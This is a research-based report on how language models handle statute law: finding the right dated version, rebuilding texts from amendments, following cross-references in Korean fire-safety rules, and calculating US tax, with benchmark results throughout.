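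Even the right version of article 219 may contain several rates. The table shows the standard rates from the Direction générale des finances publiques' *IS* (2020), except for the 2018 rates, which come from the earlier notice.

| Fiscal year opened in | Turnover below €250 million | Turnover of €250 million or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 28% up to €500,000 of profit, 33⅓% above | 28% up to €500,000 of profit, 33⅓% above |
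| 2019 | 28% up to €500,000 of profit, 31% above | 28% up to €500,000 of profit, 33⅓% above |
| 2020 | 28% | 28% up to €500,000 of profit, 31% above |
| 2021 | 26.5% | 27.5% |
| 2022 or later | 25% | 25% |

Cymbler and colleagues list one rate for each year from 2019 to 2021 (31%, 28% and 26.5%), which leaves out the largest companies. Having more than one rate in a year also complicated cross-references in the legislation. Other articles set the tax on certain payments to non-residents by referring to the paragraph of article 219 that contains the standard rate. Because that paragraph would contain more than one rate for 2019 to 2021, Giraud (2019) proposed in *Amendement No I-2904* that the other articles refer specifically to its first sentence.

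The 2019 tax rate for large companies shows how hard it can be to choose the date of the code to use. At the start of that year, article 219 set the rate on profit above €500,000 at 31% for all companies. In July, Parliament brought back the 33⅓% rate for companies with a turnover of at least €250 million. The final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi portant création d'une taxe sur les services numériques* (2019), applies this higher rate to fiscal years that opened in 2019 and closed on or after 6 March.

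Suppose a company with a turnover of €300 million uses the calendar year as its fiscal year. A filter set to 1 January 2019 retrieves the old text, which gives 31%, while one set to 31 December retrieves the text with the July change, which gives the correct 33⅓%. But if the company had closed a shortened fiscal year on 30 June 2019, the text in force on its last day would still have given 31%, although the July law applied to that year too. The system would have needed the text from a date after the fiscal year ended. As in the Chinese cases, it could only determine this from the rule on which events the new law covers.

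## Rebuilding the current text of a statute from its amendments

A date filter can select the version of a statute for a given date only if someone has compiled that version. In France, the official website Légifrance offers successive versions of most legislation. Germany has no official equivalent, and even its current texts can be updated late. Changes to the German act on data protection in telecommunications took effect on 14 May 2024. Prior, Hof and colleagues (2025) note in *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* that the official website still lacked them on 30 July 2025.

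They also give an example of the harm outdated law can do. In October 2019 a German court barred the football club SC Freiburg from playing evening and Sunday afternoon matches in its new stadium. The court relied on noise limits that a new regulation had replaced in September 2017, more than a year before the stadium's building permit. The new limits were five decibels higher.

In principle, anyone can rebuild the missing versions from the amendments, which the Federal Law Gazette has published since 1949. Prior, who also led the study of dated German questions, worked with colleagues to test whether GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, could do this.

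### What consolidation requires

*Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (Silber, 2023) explains Legistix, a program that consolidates French legislation. It uses as an example a law of 24 October 2022 that changed article L723-4 of the Commercial Code, on who may stand for election as a commercial court judge.

The program has to find the right article in its October 2021 version and then make seven changes. One replaces the second "and" in point 1 with "or". Another deletes a verb from a phrase that an earlier amendment had left as "Who were not were". The law also renumbers the article by putting a "I" at the start and turning the last paragraph into a part II.

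The law took effect on 26 October 2022, the day after its publication, but it delayed one change until 1 January 2023. That change replaces a reference to the trade directory in part II, which the same law had introduced. A program would not find part II if it looked in the old article, and it would replace the reference two months early if it made every change on 26 October. The correct result is two new versions of the article, one dated 26 October 2022 and the other 1 January 2023.

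Making changes one after another can also cause errors. Japan's Digital Agency (デジタル庁, 2024) shows an amendment to a table of contents in which article 35 becomes 36, article 36 becomes 37, and articles 37 and 38 become 38 and 39. A program that replaced the numbers in turn would change 35 to 36 and then change that 36 to 37, so two entries would then be article 37 and none would be article 36. The program has to apply all the replacements to the original table at once.

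In the United States, the date a law takes effect can depend on a condition, according to slides from the U.S. House of Representatives (2021). Someone then has to find out whether and when the condition was met. Records of amendments are also seldom complete, according to *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which makes it harder to rebuild a text and to check it.

### One word in the wrong place

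In Silber's translation, point 1 of the old French article required candidates to be on the lists of voters for the "chambers of commerce and industry and the chambers of trade and crafts". Read literally, this means both lists. The amendment changed the second "and" to "or", so either list is enough.

Suppose a program changes the first "and" instead. The article then refers to the chambers of commerce *or* industry *and* the chambers of trade and crafts, so a candidate still has to be on both lists. A baker who is only on the crafts list may stand for election under the correct text but not under the wrong one. The wrong text reads smoothly and contains the same words as the correct one in a slightly different order.

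### The German experiment

Prior and colleagues collected daily copies of the official website from 2019 to 2025 and matched each change in four codes to the gazette containing the instruction for it. GPT-4.1 extracted the instructions and their dates from the gazettes. GPT-4.1-mini then received the old section and the instruction, and returned the new section. This gave 908 pairs of amendment and section from 140 gazette documents. The model's output counted as an exact match if it was identical to the official text apart from spaces and invisible characters.

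The rebuilt sections were 93% to 99% similar to the official ones by the researchers' measures, but only 50.3% matched exactly. The table shows the results for single amendments. BERTScore, one of the similarity measures, compares words by their embeddings, so replacing a word with a synonym lowers the score only slightly.

| Code | Amendments | Exact match | Similarity (BERTScore) |
|---|---|---|---|
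| Criminal Code | 162 | 75.9% | 97.7% |
| Civil Code | 177 | 59.3% | 95.6% |
| Commercial Code | 254 | 52.8% | 97.7% |
| Income Tax Act | 315 | 30.2% | 99.0% |
| All four | 908 | 50.3% | 97.8% |

Some of the failures came from mistakes in extracting text from the gazettes, which are PDF files, many with several columns. Prior and colleagues think this particularly affected the Income Tax Act. On the other hand, they left out eight gazettes that would have been difficult. Three were too long for the model, and five contained retroactive amendments, which the daily copies of the website did not reflect correctly.

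An earlier French test had similar results. Etcheverry, Real and Chavallard (2025), in *Algorithm for Automatic Legislative Text Consolidation*, applied the finance bill for 2024 to the articles it amended. GPT-4 could process 91.3% of the cases and got 61.4% of those right. A smaller model that the researchers trained for the task could process only half of the cases, because the others were too long or contained tables. It got 63.2% of that easier half right, while GPT-4 got 73.6%. The researchers made the answer key by correcting GPT-4's output, which may have slightly favoured GPT-4.

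### Why similarity is the wrong measure

Most amendments leave nearly all of a text unchanged. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives the example of a schedule to Britain's Localism Act 2011. The paper's collection includes consecutive versions from 2012 and 2022, each about 105 kilobytes long, whose enacted text differs in a single paragraph. A program that ignored the amendment and returned the old schedule would score almost 100% for similarity to the new one.

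Prior and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing only the amended sections, but a section can still be long. They give no similarity score for the old section left unchanged, so it is unclear how much of the 93% to 99% similarity is due to the model's edits. The Income Tax Act had the highest similarity of the four codes but the lowest share of exact matches.

Similarity scores also treat legal terms like ordinary words. A synonym may be harmless in a news story, but in a statute it can replace a defined term with one that has a different meaning or none. In the French example, a measure that only counts shared words would give a perfect score to the text with the misplaced "or". The size of a change is also a poor guide to its importance. In the Thai test, Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that size was only one of several factors in how much the wrong version harmed an answer.

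Exact matching has the opposite weakness, since it counts one wrong comma as a failure. Prior and colleagues had a legal expert examine 100 randomly chosen sections that did not match to find out how much the differences mattered.

| What the error would do if the text were law | Share |
|---|---|
| Affect only spelling, punctuation or layout | 13% |
| Leave the meaning effectively unchanged | 14% |
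| Have a limited or technical effect, such as a minor error in a cross-reference | 24% |
| Change the section materially, such as a threshold or an exception | 36% |
| Make a major change or affect rights, such as "may" for "must" or "and" for "or" | 12% |
| Threaten the validity of the law | 0% |

(The published shares add up to 99%.) About half of the errors were therefore substantive. Since roughly half of all sections contained an error, about one in four rebuilt sections would have materially changed the law. The true figure may be higher, because errors in the third group can also cause harm. A wrong cross-reference can send a reader to the wrong definition, even if the expert thought the outcome would probably be similar.

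The expert judged that 78% of the faulty sections needed only small repairs, from a single word to a few sentences. But to find the errors, someone has to compare each new section with the old one and the amendment, which is much of the work the model was supposed to save.

### How errors build up

To reconstruct an old version, a program often has to apply several amendments in a row without an official text in between. Prior and colleagues tested 117 such chains, averaging 2.79 amendments each. Only 20.5% of the chains ended in an exact match, although BERTScore fell only from 97.8% to 97.3%.

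If each step succeeded or failed independently, the chance of an exact result would be the one-step success rate raised to the power of the number of steps. That gives 0.503² ≈ 0.25 for two steps and 0.503^2.79 ≈ 0.15 for the average chain of 2.79 steps. The actual result lies between these two figures. However, the four codes differed greatly in difficulty and chain length, so it is better to calculate each one separately.

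| Code | Chains | Average length | Exact matches predicted | Exact matches found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Code | 9 | 2.11 | 3 | 5 |
| Criminal Code | 28 | 2.50 | 14 | 8 |
| Commercial Code | 37 | 2.70 | 7 | 10 |
| Income Tax Act | 43 | 3.19 | 1 | 1 |
| All four | 117 | 2.79 | 25 | 24 |

The predicted and actual totals almost agree, but this is partly luck, because results were much worse than predicted for the Criminal Code and better than predicted for the Civil and Commercial Codes. The prediction is also rough, because it uses average lengths and some of the groups are small.

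A mistake in applying one amendment can prevent a model from applying the next one correctly. In an example adapted from the Criminal Code, one amendment inserts a sentence about damage of more than €10,000, and the next adds a further condition to that sentence. A model that fails to insert the sentence has nothing to add the condition to. But a later amendment can also remove an earlier mistake by replacing the whole passage.

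Many provisions have long amendment histories. Article 81 of the French tax code has had 94 versions, so rebuilding the latest from the first would take at least 93 steps. A program that got each step right 99% of the time would have only a 39% chance of completing 93 steps without an error. Prior and colleagues have built a prototype that reconstructs German law from 2019 onwards and suggest extending it to amendments since 1949. A system covering that period would need to restart from a reliable text wherever one exists, and a person would need to check the steps in between.

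### Rule-based programs and official tools

Legistix recognises the standard phrases of French amendments and translates each instruction into a line of code, such as "replace the second 'and' with 'or'". It then runs this code to rewrite the law, rather than using a language model to do so. Silber reports that Legistix can automate 93% of the operations that officials used to perform by hand.

This figure counts single operations, whereas the German 50.3% counts whole sections. The first part of the French law required seven operations on one article. If each had a 93% chance of success and failures were independent, Legistix would complete all seven about 60% of the time. It also had cleaner material, since the French government publishes its legislation as structured data. Prior and colleagues illustrate the effect of format with two rule-based systems. A Japanese one from 2008 reached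 99.47% accuracy with structured files, while a Greek one from 2016 reached 37.1% with PDFs, or 59.4% after manual corrections.

A rule-based program has the advantage that many of its failures are visible. *Executing United States Bills into Law* (Mador-Haim and Hershowitz, 2023) describes a tool that shows members and staff of the US House of Representatives how a bill would change existing law. If a bill deletes the word "President" without adding "each place it appears", the tool warns the user if the word occurs more than once. A language model can delete just one occurrence and return a complete section without a warning.

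The House tool parsed 94.5% of the 194,151 amendments in the bills of one two-year Congress but completed only 69.15%. Most of the amendments it parsed but could not complete failed because its database lacked the law being amended or because the law did not contain the words to be replaced, sometimes due to a typing error in the bill. Mador-Haim and Hershowitz don't report how many of the completed amendments were correct. The office that compiles the US Code did not use the tool to compile it, because that work also requires editorial judgment. The Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2026) reports that more than 400 House staff had access in July 2026 to the version that compares bills with current law, but gives no accuracy figure.

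Other official publishers still rely heavily on people. In Britain an editorial team does the work, according to a notice on the official page for the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025). Since October 2022, Japan has in principle updated its law database on the day a law is promulgated, according to its Digital Agency (デジタル庁, 2025), though in 2024 the agency still described preparing and checking the data as partly manual. The agency's report on trials of generative AI in legislative work, *令和7年度「法制事務における生成AIの活用等に関する技術検証」報告* (2026), covers four tools, none of them for consolidation. One suggests draft provisions, and some of its functions were still too inconsistent for practical use.

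France plans to use an AI tool called Theia to help with consolidation, according to *NOPN accélère la production des normes françaises*, a leaflet from DILA, the country's official legal publisher. The leaflet gives no accuracy figure. Silber would prefer to avoid most of the problem by having drafting software write the machine-readable instructions along with the amendment. French ministries are already trying out a drafting editor called Édile, which more than 1,300 officials have used, according to DILA's report for 2025.

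Rule-based programs also need maintenance. Germany's justice ministry has fundamentally changed its advice on how to word amending instructions (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2024), so a program built around the old phrases may fail on new gazettes.

### Newer models

There appears to be no published consolidation test of the GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 families. *A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap* (Bansal, Jindal and Wang, 2026) reports the closest recent experiment, which gave slightly older Claude models 153 bills from Idaho and New Jersey. The models had to reproduce each bill as structured data and mark exactly which words it added or deleted, but they did not have to apply the changes to a statute.

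The score for these markings runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses a change or marks one wrongly. Working alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.29 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.65. In a system that divided the work among specialised agents with their own tools, they scored 0.88 and 0.90. Text similarity in that system was 98%, which again overstated the result. The score also ignored the position of each marked passage. When Bansal and colleagues checked the surrounding words, they found that up to 12% of the passages counted as correct could have been in the wrong place.

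Models still have difficulty with longer sequences of edits. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit documents from 52 fields and then undo each edit, which should have restored the original. After 20 such steps, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had lost or damaged an average of 25% of the content. The documents were not statutes, and the edits were often more extensive than a typical amendment, so the rate of damage may be different for statutes.

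In their results, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 kept 91.5% and 91.1% of the content intact after two steps, but only 48.3% and 64.1% after 20. This suggests testing newer models on consolidating a long series of amendments, since a test of single amendments could miss large differences between models. The longer test would also have to include retroactive amendments, which change versions that a program has already rebuilt.

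## Korean fire-safety rules that depend on other rules

Even an up-to-date copy of the right section may contain only part of the rule. In South Korea, an Act sets out the general duties on fire safety, an enforcement decree and an enforcement rule add detail, and technical standards give the measurements. A question about a building tends to resemble the wording of the Act, but the answer is often in one of the more detailed texts or in another law. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) introduces SearchFireSafety, a benchmark that tests whether search systems find such provisions and whether models notice when one is missing.

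### A floor without windows

One of the benchmark's questions, which someone sent to the National Fire Agency, is about a 1,015 m² second floor with an open-air corridor along one side. The sender asks whether the corridor counts towards the floor area used to decide if this is a "windowless floor", which would need extensive equipment such as sprinklers.

Under the fire-safety decree, a floor above ground counts as windowless if the openings that meet certain conditions add up to no more than 1/30 of the floor's area. For the area, the decree refers to article 119 of the decree under the Building Act, which measures a floor by the centrelines of its walls, columns or similar partitions. Asked about a floor with a corridor open to the outside, the agency replied that this is still the area to use, not the area inside the inner walls.

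The choice of area can decide whether a floor counts as windowless. Suppose a floor has 32 m² of qualifying openings, an area of 900 m² inside the inner walls, and an area of 1,015 m² under article 119. The article 119 area is the correct one, and the floor is windowless because its openings fall short of one-thirtieth of that area, about 33.8 m². Using the smaller area would lower the threshold to 30 m², and the floor would wrongly be classed as not windowless.

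A similarity search easily finds the definition of a windowless floor, because the question uses the same words. The part of article 119 on floor area mentions neither windows nor fire, so dozens of fire-safety provisions can score as more similar to the question. The definition's reference to article 119 is the only sign that the article matters.

### Following the links

Chae and colleagues collected 131 laws and regulations as they stood on 30 April 2025 and split them into 4,467 provisions. The official website already hyperlinks references from one law to another. The researchers wrote software to recognise the usual phrases for references within a law, such as "the preceding article". They also collected 876 questions that the agency had answered and matched the laws cited in each answer to provisions in the collection.

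Their method starts with an ordinary similarity search and takes the 15 best results as "seeds". Each seed then passes some of its score to the provisions it cites:

*B*(*n*) = (1 / *L*(*n*)) × Σ *I*(*s* → *n*) × *S*(*s*) / *L*(*s*)

new score = *S*(*n*) + β × *B*(*n*) × (1 − *S*(*n*))

*S*(*n*) is the similarity between the question and provision *n*, and *B*(*n*) is the bonus *n* receives from the seeds. The sum runs over all seeds *s*, and *I*(*s* → *n*) is 1 if the seed cites *n* and 0 otherwise. *L* is the logarithm of one plus the number of links, counting outgoing links for a seed and incoming links for *n*. The weight β is 0.3.

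A provision therefore gains most when several good results cite it. It gains less if those results also cite many other provisions, or if much of the law refers to it, as may happen with an opening article. The last factor, 1 − *S*(*n*), makes the gain larger for provisions that the first search ranked low.

Suppose the definition of a windowless floor has a similarity of 0.8 and cites three provisions, including article 119, which has a similarity of 0.3. If no other provision cites article 119, its score rises from 0.30 to 0.47 (with natural logarithms). If nine provisions cite it, the score rises only to 0.35, and if 99 do, to 0.33. This penalty for being widely cited keeps out irrelevant articles, but it also reduces how much the scores of shared definitions rise. That is a weakness, because a rule on how to measure floor area is the kind of provision that many others cite.

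### What the links added

The table shows the percentage of needed provisions that appeared among the first 10 and the first 50 results.

| Search model | First 10, similarity only | First 10, with links | First 50, similarity only | First 50, with links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 48.7 | 53.3 | 69.0 | 73.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 53.8 | 54.7 | 72.8 | 74.6 |
| BGE-M3, trained on these laws | 57.3 | 58.4 | 75.2 | 76.3 |

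Links improved the weaker search model by more than four points but BGE-M3 by less than one in the first ten results. Training BGE-M3 on questions about the same laws helped it more than the links did. Chae and colleagues seem to have chosen β by comparing results on the test questions, which would slightly inflate the method's scores. In that comparison, β values of 0.7 and above made the first ten results worse than using no links.

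The gain is small partly because the average question needs only 1.5 provisions, so at least about half the questions need just one. The links are also imprecise, leading from the first results to a needed provision about 16% of the time, although that was nearly four times the rate for provisions chosen by their similarity to those results.

Better retrieval could still improve the answers considerably. GPT-4o answered 24.5% of the agency's questions acceptably without any legal text, 44.0% with the first five results from BGE-M3, and 59.0% with every provision it needed. GPT-4o also graded the answers, and two of the researchers checked its grades and found that it had failed some good answers. This test used ordinary search, so it doesn't show how much the links would improve an answer.

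### When the linked provision is missing

For a second test, Chae and colleagues had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions about pairs of linked provisions, and kept 3,395 that required both texts to answer. One asks which definition of floor area to use for the 1/30 limit. The right answer is the area within the centrelines if the prompt includes both decrees, but "Cannot be answered with the given information" if it includes only the fire-safety decree. The researchers told the models to choose that option if the text did not contain the answer.

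| Model | Correct, no text | Correct, both provisions | Abstained, both provisions | Abstained, one withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 58.4% | 81.7% | 8.1% | 52.3% |
| HyperClovaX 14B | 65.1% | 84.5% | 5.3% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3% | 79.5% | 5.7% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.5% | 86.1% | 4.5% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 85.2% | 13.4% | 72.1% |

The five models did about equally well when they were given both provisions. When one was withheld, the four open models still answered about half of the time. GPT-4o was the best at abstaining, partly because it was more cautious in general. It also abstained on 13.4% of the questions it had enough text to answer, but it answered only 1.3% of them incorrectly, compared with 9.5% for Qwen3-32B.

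Many of the answers given without the second provision, which Chae and colleagues call hallucinations, may have been correct. With no text at all, the models chose the right option for 56% to 67% of the questions, either from memory or because it looked the most plausible. If a model recalls the centreline rule and chooses it, the answer violates the instruction but states the law correctly. The marking does not separate such answers from false ones. Answering from memory is still risky, because the model may recall a definition that the legislature has since changed, and the user has no text to check it against.

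Chae and colleagues then trained the two Qwen3 models further on legal text. Both got better at answering with no text and with both provisions, but they abstained less often when one provision was missing. Chae and colleagues attribute the drop in abstention to overconfidence. The models may instead have learned more of the law, perhaps including the withheld provisions, and so relied on memory more often. The effect may not be specific to legal text. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that, on a broader benchmark from 2025, training models to reason reduced abstention by an average of 24%.

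### Whether newer models abstain more

All five models are old by late-2026 standards, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Korean test with the GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 families. The closest recent evidence concerns American case law. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) took passages from US court opinions that cite an earlier case, removed the description of what that case decided, and asked models to choose the right description from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the right description with one from another case, so the correct choice was "none of these".

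Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose a wrong description in 38% of those passages, GPT-6 Luna in 67%, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81%, and the much older GPT-4o mini in 86%. When the right description was present, each of the six chatbot-type models chose "none" at most 8% of the time. Newer models are therefore not reliably better at this, but Demir ran them at their lowest reasoning settings and did not test the largest ones. The task also differs from the Korean test, because the replacement draws the model toward a wrong answer, whereas the Korean test only leaves a provision out.

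Prior and colleagues found that, on German questions that needed several provisions, GPT-5.2 abstained far more often when it worked from search results than when it worked from memory.

A model may be more likely to abstain when given a text that lacks the answer than when given no text at all. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026), which tested video rather than law, GPT-6.1 Terra declined 47.9% of unanswerable questions when it received the video but only 5.2% when it did not. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern in the Korean test, abstaining on 14.9% of questions with no text and 72.1% with one provision, though only the prompt with the provision told it to abstain. If this pattern holds for statutes more generally, a search that returns nothing could be more dangerous than one that returns half of the rule.

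### Guessing the missing provision

A system can also look for related provisions without using citation links. *KoBLEX* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 226 questions about Korean law, most of which need two or three provisions. In one question, a man forges an official certificate and sells it to someone who uses it to apply for a job. Article 225 of the Criminal Act punishes the forger with up to ten years in prison. Article 229 covers the user but refers only to "the penalty prescribed for such crimes", without stating a prison term.

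Lee and colleagues' system, PARSER, first prompts a language model to guess the text of the relevant provisions. These guesses may be wrong, but they resemble statutes more than the question does. For each guess, a keyword search fetches 100 real provisions from a collection of more than 230,000, a second model narrows them to ten, and the first model picks one.

With GPT-4o, this raised the F1 score for finding the right provisions from 21.5 to 59.4. F1 combines the share of needed provisions that the system finds with the share of its results that are needed, so irrelevant results lower it. Much of the improvement came from discarding results. In a test with EXAONE 3.5 32B, the full system scored 48.7, but only 27.6 without the narrowing and picking. Searching with the original question instead of the guesses lowered the score further, to 21.4.

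Irrelevant provisions also seem to have made the answers worse. GPT-4o scored 55.0 out of 100 for legal accuracy with no search, 36.5 with a single ordinary search, and 67.3 with PARSER. Its guesses may fit this test unusually well because it drafted the questions, though legal experts revised them. PARSER also depends on the model guessing roughly what is missing. A model could easily guess that there is an offence of using a forged certificate, but it might not guess that a building decree defines "floor area".

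*CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026) studies a harder variant, in which the provision with the answer doesn't contain the words of the question. In its example, a rule reimburses the police for certain costs "in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)". Someone asks whose costs are reimbursed if an officer fails to complete training through their own fault. Only paragraph 4(1) mentions training and fault, so a search finds that paragraph, which doesn't state whose costs are reimbursed.

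Their solution is to have a language model read the surrounding document and write a short note for each passage, explaining what it refers to. The system stores the note with the passage, so a search for "training" can find the rule on costs. The best versions placed the right passage in the first ten results for 55% of Danish questions and 59% of Polish ones, but the paragraph that supplied the context often ranked above the one with the answer. Jalocha and Michelsen had deliberately made the test set difficult by removing questions that ordinary search could answer. They also found that about a fifth of the questions they checked were flawed.

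### How far to follow the links

Following every link soon brings in too much text. If each provision cites three others, following the links for one step adds three provisions, two steps add as many as 12 in total, and three steps as many as 39. Coupette and colleagues found that most German sections are connected through some chain of references, so a system with no limit on steps could fetch a large part of the law.

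Following citations even one step can lengthen search results more than the added provisions justify. In *Verifiable Retrieval for Legal Reasoning through Structure-driven Knowledge Graph*, Siddig, Tugeev and Georges (2026) linked 58 German codes and searched them with the facts of 12,037 cases from the Federal Court of Justice. They scored each search by the share of the court's citations it found, divided by the average length of a result in thousands of words. When the system searched by sentence, adding the provisions cited in the first results raised the score from 2.28 to 2.40, but only if the added text was left out of the length. When that text was counted, every way of expanding the results scored lower than not expanding them.

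Adding the whole section around each matching subsection increased both the share of citations found and the length of the results more than any other change. The reported figures imply that the share rose from about 10% to 15%, while the average result grew from 71 words to 415.

However, the measure penalizes every added word equally, even though a needed definition may well justify 300 irrelevant words. No model had to answer a question using the results, either. The graph's links also stay within a single code, so they could not have led from a fire-safety decree to a building decree.

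In *TUSI*, Karimi, Safayani and Basiri (2026) report a larger gain with Iranian law. Their system adds everything directly linked to the first search results, including expert commentary and Supreme Court rulings. With the best search model, the share of needed articles found rose by up to eight percentage points, to 41.2%. With keyword search, the share fell slightly, perhaps because linked articles displaced useful ones. Gemma 3 27B answered 33.0% of about 500 bar exam questions correctly without search, 36.8% with ordinary search and 37.7% with links, so the links added only about four or five correct answers. Karimi and colleagues warn that heavily cited articles bring in noise and suggest ranking the linked provisions instead of including them all.

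For questions on the Japanese Civil Code, Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei (2026), in *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles*, also followed references one step, which typically expanded a set of ten articles to between 11 and 17. They did not measure the effect of the links separately. Their searches found at least 94% of the needed articles, and most of the remaining difficulty was in reading them. With the same articles, replacing Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-235B and changing the prompt raised accuracy from 79.3% to 91.5%. A vote among nine model set-ups reached only 86.6%, which Alshehri and colleagues attribute to the weaker models making errors when given irrelevant articles. The winning system in the same competition, described by Ngo, Le and colleagues (2026) in *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026*, searched by meaning, then reranked the results, and scored 95.1%.

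A fixed number of steps is a crude limit, because only some references are essential. In the windowless-floor case, the first link leads to article 119, which the answer needs. Article 119 cites article 84 of the Building Act as its legal basis, but following that link would probably add nothing. A better rule would be to follow a reference if it supplies a definition, condition, exception or amount needed to answer the question. *LEGO* (2026) comes closer to this rule by choosing articles for the legal points they add and penalising those that repeat points already covered.

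A model with search tools could make this decision for each link as it reads. Evidence that this works for statutes is mixed so far. In *ICJ-Graph* (2026), a test on the International Court of Justice, citation-tracing tools helped every model predict which cases a document cited, but for legal provisions, the better set of tools varied by model.

A system that follows a cross-reference also has to retrieve the right version of the cited provision. SearchFireSafety contains the law as of a single day, and the German graph contains only current text, so neither tests this. If the building decree had changed its method of measuring floors last year, a question about an older inspection might need the old article 119 together with the current definition of a windowless floor. A system that applied its date filter only to the first search could then fetch the wrong version of article 119.

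## US tax problems that run through several linked sections

The Korean tests were mainly about finding linked provisions. A model can also go wrong when its prompt already contains every provision it needs, because it still has to combine them correctly and exclude those that do not apply. Tax law is well suited to testing this because the answer is often an amount of money that a program can check.

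The best-known test is SARA, which Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme published in 2020. They edited nine sections of the US tax code to be unambiguous and self-contained, and wrote 376 short cases. In 276 of these, the model decides whether a claim about the law is correct. In the other 100, it calculates someone's tax. The researchers also translated every section and case by hand into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026, *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*).

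According to *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), GPT-3 made clear reasoning errors, especially on made-up statutes. The 276 claims are the same tax questions on which extra training on citations did little to help GPT-3.5-turbo. OpenAI used SARA to demonstrate GPT-4's reasoning at its launch, but exact amounts remained difficult. In *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues gave several models all the statutes and asked for the tax due. GPT-4o got 10% of the amounts right, GPT-4.1 42% and GPT-5.1 82%.

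### One deduction, step by step

Padye (2024), in *AI-Driven Statutory Reasoning via Software Engineering Methods*, an article in the MIT Computational Law Report, works through a problem of this kind. Alice and Bob are married and file a joint tax return for 2018, with an adjusted gross income of $216,350. Alice was born on 1 January 1981 and Bob on 30 December 1975. They claim only the standard deduction, a fixed amount that taxpayers can subtract instead of itemizing their deductions. To find their taxable income, a model has to take these steps through the tax code as it stood in April 2024:

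1. Section 63(b) defines taxable income, for people who do not itemize, as adjusted gross income minus the standard deduction.
2. Section 63(c)(1) makes the standard deduction the sum of a basic and an additional amount.
3. Section 63(c)(2)(A) sets the basic amount for a joint return at 200% of the figure in subparagraph (C), which is $3,000.
4. Section 63(c)(7)(A) replaces that $3,000 with $12,000 for tax years that begin after 31 December 2017 and before 1 January 2026. The year 2018 qualifies, so the basic amount is $24,000.
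5. Section 63(c)(4) increases the $3,000 for inflation, but section 63(c)(7)(B) switches this off for the same period. It has its own inflation adjustment for the $12,000, which starts only after 2018.
6. For the additional amount, section 63(c)(3) refers to subsection (f), which grants $600 for a taxpayer who has reached 65 by the end of the year. It grants the same for a spouse of that age who also meets a condition in section 151(b). Alice is 37 and Bob is 43, so they get nothing extra.

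Their taxable income is therefore $216,350 − (2 × $12,000) = $192,350.

A model that stopped at the third step would subtract $6,000 and answer $210,350. Its citation would look fine because the subparagraph it cites still contains the $3,000 figure. Only the temporary rule, five paragraphs later, shows that the figure does not apply.

Claude 3 Opus could usually solve problems like this one when it had the statutes and explained its reasoning. However, it and GPT-4 both failed when Padye asked for the couple's basic standard deduction for 2025. For that year, the $12,000 needs an inflation adjustment under section 1(f)(3). The adjustment requires replacing one base year with another, which triggers a further rule that changes the formula. When Padye had Claude 3 Opus make one substitution at a time and write out the revised statute after each, it reached $30,000, which Padye gives as the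 correct answer.

That answer appears to be $100 too high. Padye supplies a price index of 138.2 for 2017 and 172.5 for 2024, so the $12,000 rises by about $2,978. The statute rounds the increase down to a multiple of $50, or $2,950. That brings the amount to $14,950, which doubles to $29,900. Padye seems to have rounded to the nearest $50 instead. When a problem links this many provisions, the person writing the answer key can make mistakes as well as the model.

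### Calculating directly or writing a program

Jurayj and colleagues compared three ways of answering SARA's 100 tax questions. In the first, the model read the statutes and the case and calculated the tax directly. In the second, it translated both into a Prolog program, and a solver (software that applies logical rules mechanically) worked out the answer. In the third, the solver already had the hand-made translation of the statutes, so the model translated only the facts of the case, after seeing five similar cases with their translations. An answer had to be right to the nearest dollar, and a program that failed or ran for more than ten seconds counted as a refusal.

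They also estimated what each method would cost if its provider had to pay for its mistakes. If a method overstates the tax, the provider pays the full excess. If it understates the tax, the provider pays a penalty of 20% of the shortfall, but only when the shortfall exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the tax due. A refusal costs $270, the average amount an American spends on filing. An answer that is $20,000 too high therefore costs $20,000, while one that is $20,000 too low costs at most $4,000.

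| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| | Own translation | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| | Hand-translated statutes | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |
| o3 | Direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| | Own translation | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| | Hand-translated statutes | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60 |
| GPT-4.1 | Direct | 48 | 52 | 0 | $533 |
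| | Own translation | 39 | 31 | 30 | $229 |
| | Hand-translated statutes | 87 | 8 | 5 | $248 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Direct | 74 | 26 | 0 | $304 |
| | Own translation | 38 | 10 | 52 | $250 |
| | Hand-translated statutes | 40 | 16 | 44 | $379 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct | 22 | 78 | 0 | $739 |
| | Own translation | 11 | 43 | 46 | $2,099 |
| | Hand-translated statutes | 78 | 18 | 4 | $469 |

When the models translated everything themselves, all five gave fewer wrong answers, mostly because they refused more often. Only o3 also gave more correct answers. The cost estimates are rough because a few large overstatements can dominate the average. For example, GPT-4.1's average cost of $248 has a margin of error of $342.

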